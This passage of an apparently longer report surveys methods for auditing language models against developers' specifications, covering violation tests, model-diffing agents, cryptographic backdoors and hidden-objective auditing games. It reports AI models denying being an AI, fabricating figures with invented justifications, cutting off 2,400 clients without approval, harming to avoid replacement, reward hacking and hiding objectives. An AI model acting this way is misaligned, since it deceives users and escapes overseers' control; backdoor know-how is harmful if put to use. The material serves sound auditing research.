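SPECA, an auditing system, uses a language model to extract every requirement from the protocol documents, looking for words such as "must" and "should". Each requirement gets an identifier that points back to its source. The system then looks in each client for the code that should implement the requirement, and checks whether it exists, is correct and covers the edge cases. When a client fails a check, SPECA looks for the same mistake in the others. Teams that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes, which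 weakens comparisons between clients but makes this search more productive.

Kamba and Sannai entered SPECA in a four-week contest to find security problems in an Ethereum upgrade, which covered eleven clients. The organizers accepted 17 of its 54 reports (31%), slightly more than the 28% they accepted from all entrants. Thirteen of the 17 came from checking other clients for a known mistake. A person spent about 40 minutes checking and completing a typical report, which works out to roughly two hours per accepted report when the time spent on rejected ones is included.

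The accepted findings were minor. Sixteen were "informational", the lowest category, and one was of low severity. SPECA found none of the contest's seven problems of medium or high severity. The results also do not show that it can find a mistake common to all clients. Ethereum needs two kinds of client, one to agree on the order of transactions and one to carry them out. SPECA had no accepted finding in Lighthouse, a client of the first kind, or Geth, a client of the second. So no accepted finding covered every client of either kind, and comparing the other clients with these two might have exposed some of the same bugs.

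Of the 37 rejected reports, 21 rested on a wrong assumption about whom a client may trust. SPECA treated messages from the second kind of client as possibly hostile, while the contest rules treated them as safe. A checklist made from the protocol alone was not enough, because the trust rules were written elsewhere. Another eight reports described known problems, three were outside the contest's scope, and only five resulted from misreading the code.

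Kamba and Sannai later ran an improved version of SPECA against the contest's list of confirmed problems. In clients of the first kind, it found three of the eleven problems rated low severity or higher, including two of the three most severe. They calculate that this beats 49 of the 51 human auditors. The comparison favors SPECA, because they had improved it by studying what it missed in the same contest, and because the count leaves out false alarms.

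SPECA also reads source code, which an auditor with black-box access cannot do. Even an auditor with full access would find no line of code in a language model that implements a given rule. The auditor has to find a prompt that makes the model break the rule.

### A developer's model as its own judge

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a minimum standard that a developer's language model should follow the developer's own specification when that same model judges the outputs. The developer would have little reason to claim that this judge was biased against it.

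The researchers took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from an early version of Anthropic's constitution, and 23 from Google's rules for Sparrow, a chatbot from 2022. GPT-4.1 generated situations that would test each statement, then wrote prompts for them. For the statement that the model should be "rationally optimistic", a prompt might come from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. A model that guarantees success next time breaks the rule. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and gave the judge examples of good and bad answers.

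When each model judged its own answers, the compliance rates were 82% for Anthropic's model, 76% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. These rates don't rank the developers fairly, because each model was tested against a different document, and it is unclear whether Sparrow's rules still apply to Google's models. The researchers also chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so the rates don't measure how often the models violate their specifications in ordinary use. Averaging the verdicts of three developers' judges gave similar scores, so judging themselves does not seem to have raised the models' scores much.

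The judges' explanations were sometimes more informative than the scores. Nearly every model scored badly on a statement about preventing imminent harm. The statement requires the model to act when someone is in danger, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In one test the models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them all as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the wording but missed its purpose, and that the wording needs correcting. Although checking against the text produced a false alarm, it drew attention to a badly written rule. Comparing the models with each other would not have done so, because they all responded in the same sensible way.

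### About 200 rules under pressure

SpecEval's prompts were single messages. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) describes a study that split a later, 30,000-word version of Anthropic's constitution into 205 rules. An AI agent called Petri tried to make each model break every rule, in conversations of up to 30 turns with simulated tools. Other language models then reviewed the suspicious conversations and confirmed or rejected each apparent violation. The researchers did the same with 197 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. The table gives the share of conversations with a confirmed violation.

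| Model | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | – | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | – | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4% | 6.1% |

Both companies' models improved from one generation to the next. But most models were tested in only about 200 conversations, so a difference such as 7.3% versus 4.4% could easily be chance. The drops in violation rate from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and from GPT-4o to GPT-5 are clearer. The researchers' breakdown of the reviewing stage gives lower counts for Anthropic's constitution, such as 8 violations for Sonnet 4.5 instead of 15, but the Claude models stay in the same order.

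The oldest kinds of failure had disappeared from the 4.6 models. Opus 4.5 had written code for attacking industrial control systems when the user called it training material, and Sonnet 4.5 had dropped its ethical objections whenever the user pushed back. The remaining violations often involved instructions from the company deploying the model. Opus 4.6, posing as a customer-service employee, denied being an AI five times in one conversation. In another, while monitoring a network at night, it mistook a routine backup for an attack and cut off 2,400 clients when its supervisors hadn't replied after three minutes.

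The researchers suggest that such failures may come from competing instructions in the constitution rather than poor training. That is plausible for the network case, where the model had to weigh a possible attack against the harm of acting alone. It is less convincing for the denials, because the constitution tells Claude to follow most instructions from companies but never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

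OpenAI's models had different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 recognized signs of mania in a user and declined to help plan an investor pitch, then wrote a complete business plan two turns later. GPT-5.1 obeyed a developer's instruction to steer users' political views, although the Model Spec does not let developers override its rules for that purpose.

Testing a model against another developer's specification helps explain why models behave differently. Three of Sonnet 4.6's eleven violations of OpenAI's Model Spec reflected disagreements between that document and Anthropic's constitution. For example, Sonnet 4.6 refused to help market tobacco. Under the Model Spec, a model should help without moralizing, while the constitution leaves room for moral judgment. An auditor comparing Sonnet 4.6 with an OpenAI model would have seen the difference, but would have needed both documents to find that neither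 model had broken its own rules.

The low rates for the newest models depend on how Petri searched. The researchers also ran SURF, a tool that looks for single prompts that reliably cause a violation, on 55 of the most important rules in the constitution. SURF found 106 violations by Sonnet 4.6, and 72% of them involved invented data, sources or mathematics. In one, the model correctly calculated a monthly deposit of $132.42, then reported the $154.47 that the user had demanded and made up a reason for the difference. Petri had largely missed this weakness in the same model under the same rules. SURF's count is not a failure rate, because the tool concentrates on whatever produces violations, but it shows that one set of tests can leave a common violation almost undetected.

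### Three failure rates for GPT-4o

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own public test, a set of 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each conversation comes with a note on what counts as compliance in that case. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

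GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's everyday prompts but only 11.7% of Petri's hostile conversations. In *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), it failed 36% of the prompts that tested the Model Spec's firmest rules. Rhodes and Singer wrote four prompts for each rule, from a direct request to one that applied pressure. If one failure counts as breaking a rule, GPT-4o broke 71% of them. The studies used different prompts, judges and pass marks, so there is no reason to expect their figures to match, and a reported percentage means very little without those details.

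Errors can enter when rules are extracted from the specification, before any model answers a prompt. Rhodes and Singer had a person compare 56 extracted rules with the original passages, and 95% were faithful. But extraction tended to drop qualifications, which makes models look less compliant than they are. Suppose a specification calls for short refusals except when someone is in danger, but the extracted rule is only "keep refusals short". A model that refuses a dangerous request and then explains where to get help would fail the check even though it followed the specification.

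Failure rates also depend on the judge. On the answers that Rhodes and Singer had judged more than once, GPT-4o failed 35% of the tests of firm rules according to a Claude judge, 22.5% according to Google's and 42.5% according to OpenAI's. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which is reassuring for a customer choosing between them but doesn't settle whether a particular output breaks a rule, as an auditor must. The comparison of twelve models showed that judges often disagree about compliance and tend to favour models similar to themselves.

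### Rules that contradict each other

Sometimes no output can satisfy the specification. Zhang and colleagues looked for such faults by finding prompts on which models disagreed. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in the specification's text, without testing how any model behaves.

The VeriSpec system splits the Model Spec into 405 rules. Each rule records when it applies, what it requires, and its level of authority, because under the Model Spec a higher-level rule overrides a lower one. Two rules are inconsistent if they have the same authority and some possible situation triggers both, but no response can satisfy both given the surrounding examples and exceptions.

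VeriSpec sorts the specification's rules into 32 groups by topic and authority, because checking every pair of rules would take more than 80,000 comparisons, most of them between unrelated rules. Claude Opus 5 then examines each group five times. To report an inconsistency, it has to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response would satisfy the rules, and show that nothing else in the specification resolves the conflict.

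VeriSpec reported 13 possible inconsistencies in the version of 18 August 2026, and two human reviewers confirmed five. The whole search cost about $56. Without the burden of proof, the same model reported 221 inconsistencies in the same groups, and the reviewers confirmed only three. When Xie and colleagues simply gave the model the whole document, it reported 16, none of which was real.

In one confirmed case, a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. The rule against making changes the user did not request conflicts with the rule that code should run. In a second case, a local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission, but the Model Spec requires it to tell the user about anything it omits for legal reasons.

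Two of the five cases are weaker than the rest. In one, the rule says only that code should "typically" run, which allows exceptions. In the other, a mother who has put her child at risk asks for reassurance that she is a good mother. One rule permits but does not require the model to be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image, and another forbids flattery. A model can satisfy both by not using the permission, so the case does not fit Xie and colleagues' definition.

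OpenAI responded positively to the report and began discussing the five cases internally. Some of the cases may no longer apply, because OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec two months after the August version. A search like this is worth doing before an auditor tests behaviour, because if two rules conflict, both a judge and a reference model will follow one of them, and the target may be blamed for following the other.

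### Which version did the developer use?

Xie and colleagues object to inferring faults in a specification from how models behave. Developers revise their specifications and models on separate schedules, and outsiders do not know which version of the specification a developer used to train a given model. Two models may disagree because the specification is faulty, because they were trained on different versions, or because one did not learn the specification well. And if the specification is faulty but all the models resolve the problem in the same way, comparing them will not reveal the fault.

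The objection is strong against conclusions about why a model behaves as it does. Rhodes and Singer tested GPT-4o against a December 2025 version of the Model Spec, which came out sixteen months after the version of GPT-4o they used, so the model's failures cannot be evidence that training on that text went wrong. Guo and Wolfe likewise expect newer models to score higher on OpenAI's tests partly because the Model Spec has changed since the older models were trained.

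Age does not explain all the failures. Rhodes and Singer also tested GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that version of the Model Spec. It failed 32% of a matched set of prompts about firm rules, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Two Claude models, which Anthropic had not built to follow OpenAI's document, failed 22% and 23%. A reference model from another developer may therefore follow the target's specification better than the target does, although this comparison used a single Claude judge.

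The objection is weaker if the auditor only wants to know whether the model does what its developer currently says it should. An output that breaks the published rules is a violation, whatever text the developer used in training. The auditor still has to name the version used for the test. If the developer promised only to follow the version in force when it released the model, the auditor has to use that one. Versions also matter when comparing two models from one developer, since the models may differ only because they were built to different versions.

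### What each method would miss

Checking outputs against the text still requires interpretation. A judge deciding whether an answer is "objective" has to settle what the word means, just as a programmer does when implementing a requirement. A single judge's interpretation is also harder to question, because a verdict of "compliant" doesn't show whether another reader would have disagreed. Two implementations based on different interpretations of the rule give different outputs, which at least shows that the rule needs attention.

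| Situation | Comparing implementations | Checking outputs against the text |
|---|---|---|
| Target and reference break a clear rule in the same way | Nothing visible | Finds it, unless the judge makes the same mistake |
| Only the target breaks the rule | A difference, on inputs that trigger the violation | Finds it, if a test triggers it and the judge is right |
| The text allows two readings | A difference, if the implementations read it differently | The judge may choose one reading without any sign of doubt |
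| The text does not cover the case | A difference, if the implementations fill the gap differently | No test, because there is no statement to make one from |

A second implementation has the clearest advantage in the last row. A checklist made from the drawing program's specification would not have covered the lost hue, which was found only because the versions differed. A comparison can also run on any input, including real user requests, whereas the tests in SpecEval all began with a statement in the document.

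Checking outputs against the text is better than comparing models at finding mistakes that the target and the reference share, such as the five matching refusals to write an essay against vaccines. The auditor doesn't need to check every output. After comparing the two models, the auditor could sample 300 inputs on which they agreed and check the target's outputs against the text. If the judge finds no violations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share of agreements that hide a violation. If the judge misses half of all violations, the bound rises to about 2%. If the judge misreads a rule in the same way as both models, the sample provides no protection against violations of that rule.

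### Asking developers to report adherence

Outsiders could avoid some of this guesswork if developers published more. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, proposes that developers report how well their models follow their specifications and how they try to ensure this. In the document published with each new model, they would give test results for every behaviour in the specification or explain why there were none. They would also publish results from models in use and keep a public list of serious violations.

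Descriptions of a company's procedures can cover causes of failure that tests on a finished model would miss. In July 2025, an unauthorized change to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make antisemitic comments. Chan points out that xAI's risk framework from the following month described no measures against such changes. A developer could also name an employee responsible for adherence or let outsiders confirm that the published instructions are the ones in use.

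Some of this reporting already happens. OpenAI has published its test prompts and results, and Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to its constitution. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give their model specs to the AI Office. But Chan thinks they probably have to document adherence only for behaviour connected with systemic risks, such as manipulating people.

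Chan acknowledges that outsiders would find it hard to verify such reports, and that a score of 95% may mean little without knowing how hard the tests were. Publishing the prompts and answers would help with both problems, because an auditor could repeat the tests with another judge or send the same prompts to a reference model. Each result should also include the version of the specification, which would answer part of Xie and colleagues' objection.

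Even a perfect score would not rule out behaviour that the developer left out of the specification. Chan gives the example of a secret loyalty, which a company is unlikely to publish as a rule. Reporting scores could also encourage developers to remove difficult rules or make them vaguer, which would raise scores without changing the models. An auditor should therefore check what has changed in the specification before treating a higher score as an improvement.

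## Searching for differences that appear only on rare inputs

Auditors can find a violation only if a test input triggers it, whether they compare implementations or check outputs against the specification. Some behaviour is so rare that ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it.

### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose the target and the reference differ on a fraction *p* of all inputs. The chance that *n* randomly drawn inputs include at least one of these is

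1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If two implementations differ on one input in a million, 10,000 random inputs have about a 1% chance of revealing the difference. The auditor would need about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance. If the implementations agreed on all 10,000 inputs, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement would be 3 in 10,000, which is true but 300 times the actual rate.

A difference that appears only on rare inputs can still matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs about 1,000 times. Rerunning a fixed set of prompts won't reveal the difference if none of them triggers it.

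An auditor can improve the odds of finding a rare difference by guessing which inputs are likely to reveal it. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only about one obscure medicine, which comes up in 1 in 10,000 requests, and only in 1 in 100 of those. The overall rate is one in a million, but 300 questions about that medicine give a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous advice at least once. As with SURF's count of violations, however, the number of failures found among chosen inputs doesn't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the same criticism of automated searches for failures in general.

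### Estimating rates that are too low to sample

Eshra and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating a rare behaviour's probability in stages. Their method draws random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, and varies these to produce new prompts whose answers are at least as extreme. It then repeats this with a higher threshold and multiplies the shares kept at each stage. For example, six stages that each keep a tenth of the prompts give a probability of one in a million. They used the method to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 queries. Their prompts are strings of tokens generated by a formula, so they present the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

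Jones and colleagues instead forecast the risk in a large set of prompts from a smaller one. They measure how likely each prompt in the smaller set is to produce the behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and extend the trend among the riskiest prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. They assume that the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts, from 6 to 4 and then about 2.7. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should therefore produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

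Both methods need warning signs. If a model behaves normally until a prompt contains an exact code word, it also behaves normally on near misses, so there is no trend to follow. The auditor also has to know which behaviour to measure.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Across 60 comparisons, the rates of misbehaviour predicted from these replies correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But one kind of cheating, which they call calculator hacking, was 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7). They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

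Even with this much data, Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, 30 times the one-in-a-million rate. They also note that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently, so a test that finds no misbehaviour may not predict behaviour in use.

### Agents that write their own prompts

Earlier black-box comparisons of language models mostly used a fixed set of prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), for example, describes sending 1,000 prompts from real conversations to two models. Another model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the system groups similar differences into general hypotheses. A difference that affects one prompt in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a set of 1,000.

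Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that chooses its own prompts and adapts its approach to the answers. The agent starts with one ordinary request, such as a question about removing a wine stain, then explores freely. On each of its ten turns, it can request up to five answers to a prompt from each model. It sees the answers but not the models' reasoning.

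The agent's instructions tell it to assume that the models are identical until it finds strong evidence that they differ. When it suspects a difference, it has to test the idea on new prompts and look for cases where its prediction fails. It must then report what the difference is and when it occurs, or that it found none. The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting request each time.

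The agents compared pairs of Google's Gemini models and found differences that the researchers confirmed in spot checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline number when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. Few of these differences would violate a specification. A more likely violation is that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every answer with a line break, even when told not to.

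### Two identical models

Agents told to find differences may report differences that don't exist, especially when answers vary at random. Google DeepMind therefore had the agents compare a model with itself, so that every reported difference was a false alarm. The false alarm rate was low but not zero.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many runs. The agents' instructions set a significance level of 5%. If each run had exactly that chance of a false alarm, 50 runs on identical models would produce 2.5 false findings on average, and at least one 92% of the time. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) argues that the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are wrong, is a key measure for such searches. If 50 runs produced eight true findings and two false ones, that share would be 20%, and an auditor would have to repeat the tests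 behind all ten to identify the false ones.

### Planted behaviours with known triggers

To test whether the agents could find a specific difference, the researchers gave one of two otherwise identical models a hidden instruction to answer in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British spelling. A separate model checked each prompt and inserted the instruction only if the prompt met a condition, so that the two models would otherwise behave alike.

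All 50 starting requests met the two easiest of the seven conditions, which were being in English and being under 30 words long. Only four mentioned an animal and none contained a spelling mistake, so the agent usually had to come across those triggers by itself.

The agents often solved the problem fully or in part. One reported that a model answered short English prompts in French but switched to English when a prompt exceeded about 180 characters, which is close to the real limit of 30 words. Another missed that spelling mistakes triggered British spelling and instead reported that the models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently. That prompt has no spelling mistake, so the finding was either a false alarm or a side effect of the experiment.

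Agents were generally much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. Google DeepMind cautions that this may reflect the behaviours and triggers it chose, but the gap is also to be expected. One French answer to "What do cats eat?" reveals the behaviour, while the trigger could be the animal, the question mark, or the prompt's language or length. The agent has to vary the prompt to find out which. An auditor also needs the trigger to estimate how often the violation occurs and to check that the developer has fixed it.

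None of the conditions was extremely rare, since people often misspell words and mention animals. The experiment is good evidence that agents can find differences their starting prompts do not contain, but it did not test whether they can find a trigger that almost nobody would type.

### Comparing two models or examining one

The researchers also tested an almost identical agent that could question only the altered model. It often noticed behaviour as strange as avoiding the letter "e", so they planted subtler changes: answers about 10% longer than usual, the opposite convention for writing mathematics, and the opposite indentation in Python code. The agent that could question two models almost always scored higher.

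In one case, a mention of an animal was supposed to change the indentation. The agent with both models noticed that one indented by four spaces and the other by two, but missed the trigger. The agent with only one model reported that the model named nearly every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby, which may well be true but was not the planted change.

This result favours comparison partly because of how the researchers chose the behaviours. Two-space indentation is normal, so it stands out only next to a model that uses four spaces. The reference was also ideal, since it was the same model without the change. An auditor who has only another company's model for comparison would see many other differences. If the specification required four spaces, an auditor who had read it could find the violation by examining one model.

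### True differences, but not the hidden one

Google DeepMind had the agents compare Google's small Gemma 2 model with a version that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. No agent reported this assumption, which affects answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding. The agents did find several other differences, and the ones Google DeepMind checked appeared to be real. The trained model wrote shorter answers with less formatting, and in dangerous situations it did not mention that it was an AI.

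Google DeepMind attributes the result to the test model, not the agents. Training a model to have one odd behaviour often changes it in other ways, and those side effects may be easier to notice than the behaviour itself. A reader commenting on the post suggested that the model had also learned the style of its training examples, which were short and plainly formatted. The reader proposed training it on its own normal answers instead, which should leave fewer side effects.

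The explanation is plausible, but the failure still matters to auditors because real developers also change many things at once when they train a model, and an auditor cannot ask for a target with only one difference. Each agent stops once it has confirmed a single finding, so 50 agents may keep reporting the same few obvious differences. An auditor could give later agents a list of what earlier ones had found and tell them to look for something else. A specification would also help. If it forbids assumptions about a user's gender, the auditor can test for them by asking the model about wedding clothes.

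This case shows that an agent can miss a behaviour even when fairly ordinary questions would trigger it. The researchers tried only one model of this kind, so the result does not show how often such searches fail.

### A trigger that no efficient search can find

A developer could also deliberately plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger activates. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that comparison can fail completely to detect a backdoor, even with a perfect reference. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

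The proof uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The dishonest company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and treats part of every input as a possible signature on the rest. On almost all inputs the signature is invalid, and the classifier gives its original answer. If the signature is valid, it gives whatever answer the company wants.

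Suppose an auditor has both the honest classifier and the altered one and can query them freely. The two classifiers differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To find a difference, the auditor would have to produce such a signature without the secret key, which a secure signature scheme prevents. If a random guess were valid with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a billion queries a day for a thousand years would have about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of success. An agent that chose its inputs cleverly would do no better in practice, because trying invalid signatures doesn't reveal how to make a valid one.

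The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. The theorem also limits the auditor to efficient methods, whose running time does not grow too fast as the keys get longer. It concerns classifiers, although a language model's prompt also has ample room for a signature. The theorem covers only backdoors that somebody builds on purpose, so it is no reason to think that faults arising by accident in training are equally hard to find.

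A perfect reference would become useful once the auditor had an input that triggers the backdoor. Exploiting the backdoor requires sending such an input, so an auditor who later ran the bank's real applications through the honest classifier would see a different decision on that application. However, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that seeing some triggering inputs does not help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

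*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot install a cryptographically protected backdoor merely by labelling training examples according to a secret rule. If the model learns to recognize the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognize it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. But the defender in the proof can see the weights and already has examples of the trigger, so the result gives little assurance to an auditor with only black-box access.

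### What access to weights and training data adds

An auditor who reads the altered classifier's code could find the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but still could not produce a trigger. For some simple networks, they also built backdoors that an auditor cannot detect even with the weights and the training data. These backdoors rely on stronger assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

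Anthropic studied a less extreme case in 2025, when four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The company had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 and compared what an auditor could learn from outside the model and from inside it.

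They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws, such as a supposed preference for answers that recommend films or put chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting most of them and taught it not to admit this. An automated questioner then almost never got it to reveal the objective. Two methods that avoid addressing the model as an assistant also failed: having it write the user's next message, and having it continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. On Anthropic's original model, these methods had revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

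The researchers found a clue inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recurring patterns. One pattern was active both when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the training documents that described the flaws. But it was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers did not have a team audit the rebuilt model, so they could not say whether the clue would have led anyone to the objective. The training documents would have been far more direct evidence, because they describe the flaws in plain words.

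However, an auditor checking a specification may not need to discover the objective, because the model's odd habits were visible in ordinary answers. When asked about photosynthesis, it gave an efficiency as both a percentage and odds, then recommended documentaries. A comparison with the original Llama would probably have exposed such habits, even if it didn't explain them.

A larger experiment found that access to a model's internals does not always help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. The table gives its average success rate with different tools.

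| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without the weights, but they require more control over the input than an ordinary chat service may allow. Much of their success also came from the automatically generated prompts. When the agent wrote its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

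Tools that examine or change a model's internal activity helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The agent sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

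Some auditors may be able to see more than a model's answers but less than its full weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that needs only the scores a model gives to each possible next token. It amplifies the differences between these scores and a reference model's, which can bring out words the audited model would rarely produce. On the AuditBench models, it performed as well as a method that analyses the weights directly. It also worked without the original model, using a reference that had received a safety prompt. The method makes rare outputs easier to see, but the auditor still has to choose the inputs.

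## Building a second model from a published specification

The most direct way to apply independent reimplementation to a language model would be to build a second model from the developer's published specification and compare it with the developer's own model. Copyright is no obstacle, since OpenAI has dedicated its Model Spec to the public domain, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, notes that Anthropic released its constitution on effectively the same terms.

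Nobody appears to have published an audit that used a second model built from the specification. Ahmed and colleagues audited models against their developers' documents without building another model. In the nearest work, researchers trained open-weight models on constitutions for other reasons, mostly to learn how to shape a model's behaviour. Their results give some idea of how closely a reference model built for an audit would follow its specification.

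### Open models trained on a constitution

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven characters, such as humorous, poetic or loving. Each character had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the small model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 descriptions of its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those as well.

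Before this training, the three models differed considerably in which of about 150 character traits they preferred to express (the average correlation between their rankings was 0.44). Training on the "loving" constitution raised the correlation to 0.87. This removed much of the difference between the starting models, as an auditor would want from a reference. But a warm tone is much easier to learn than a document with hundreds of rules and exceptions.

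Example answers alone may not teach a model which rule they illustrate. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on documents about two different specifications. Both specifications described a preference for the same cheeses, one because they were affordable and the other because they were American. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, one copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. A reference model could similarly match every example in its training data but learn the wrong rule.

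Li and colleagues also tested this method on a safety problem. They put models in charge of a company's email, let them discover that they might be replaced, and measured how often the models did something harmful to prevent it. Training on documents about a specification and then on example conversations cut the rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. The comparison method, based on deliberative alignment, trained the models on answers that included reasoning about the relevant policy. This cut the rates to 48% and 14%, although with far more examples the comparison method caught up on Qwen3-32B.

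In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used a constitution that looks more like a real one. It had five rules for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer the listed cheeses. They included the last two because the original model had no such preferences, so any change would be obvious. After training on documents and example answers, and with rewards from a judge model, the models almost always chose a listed cheese and the American company.

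They followed the more important rules less well. They cheated less on simple writing tasks, but about as often as before on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. They lied about facts less at first, but later did so almost as often as before. Khursheed and colleagues trained three versions that gave different reasons for the rules, and two of them took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in the test with the company's email. Such a model would be a reliable reference for the specification's rules on cheese, but not for its rules on honesty.

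Open versions of deliberative alignment have used companies' safety policies. *STAR-1* (2025) describes combining 41,000 instructions with policies drawn from the rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and having a reasoning model write out its reasoning and answers. A model trained on this mixture of rules could not serve as the reference for any one company's rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a similar transfer from stronger models to weaker ones, in which the weaker model is given reasoning that refers to the policies but never the policies themselves.

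Only Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the full constitution of a commercial model. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's text into 329 items that a judge could score separately, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They then scored answers on 89 of the items and trained Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS models on the answers with the highest weighted scores. They aimed to steer models, for example by raising the weight on conservative arguments, not to audit Claude.

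The constitution does not specify how much weight to give honesty relative to helpfulness, so Gaebler and colleagues had each model rank sample answers and calculated weights from its rankings. Two auditors could therefore start from the same constitution and build reference models that behave differently whenever two of its aims conflict.

### Code, a prompted model or a trained one

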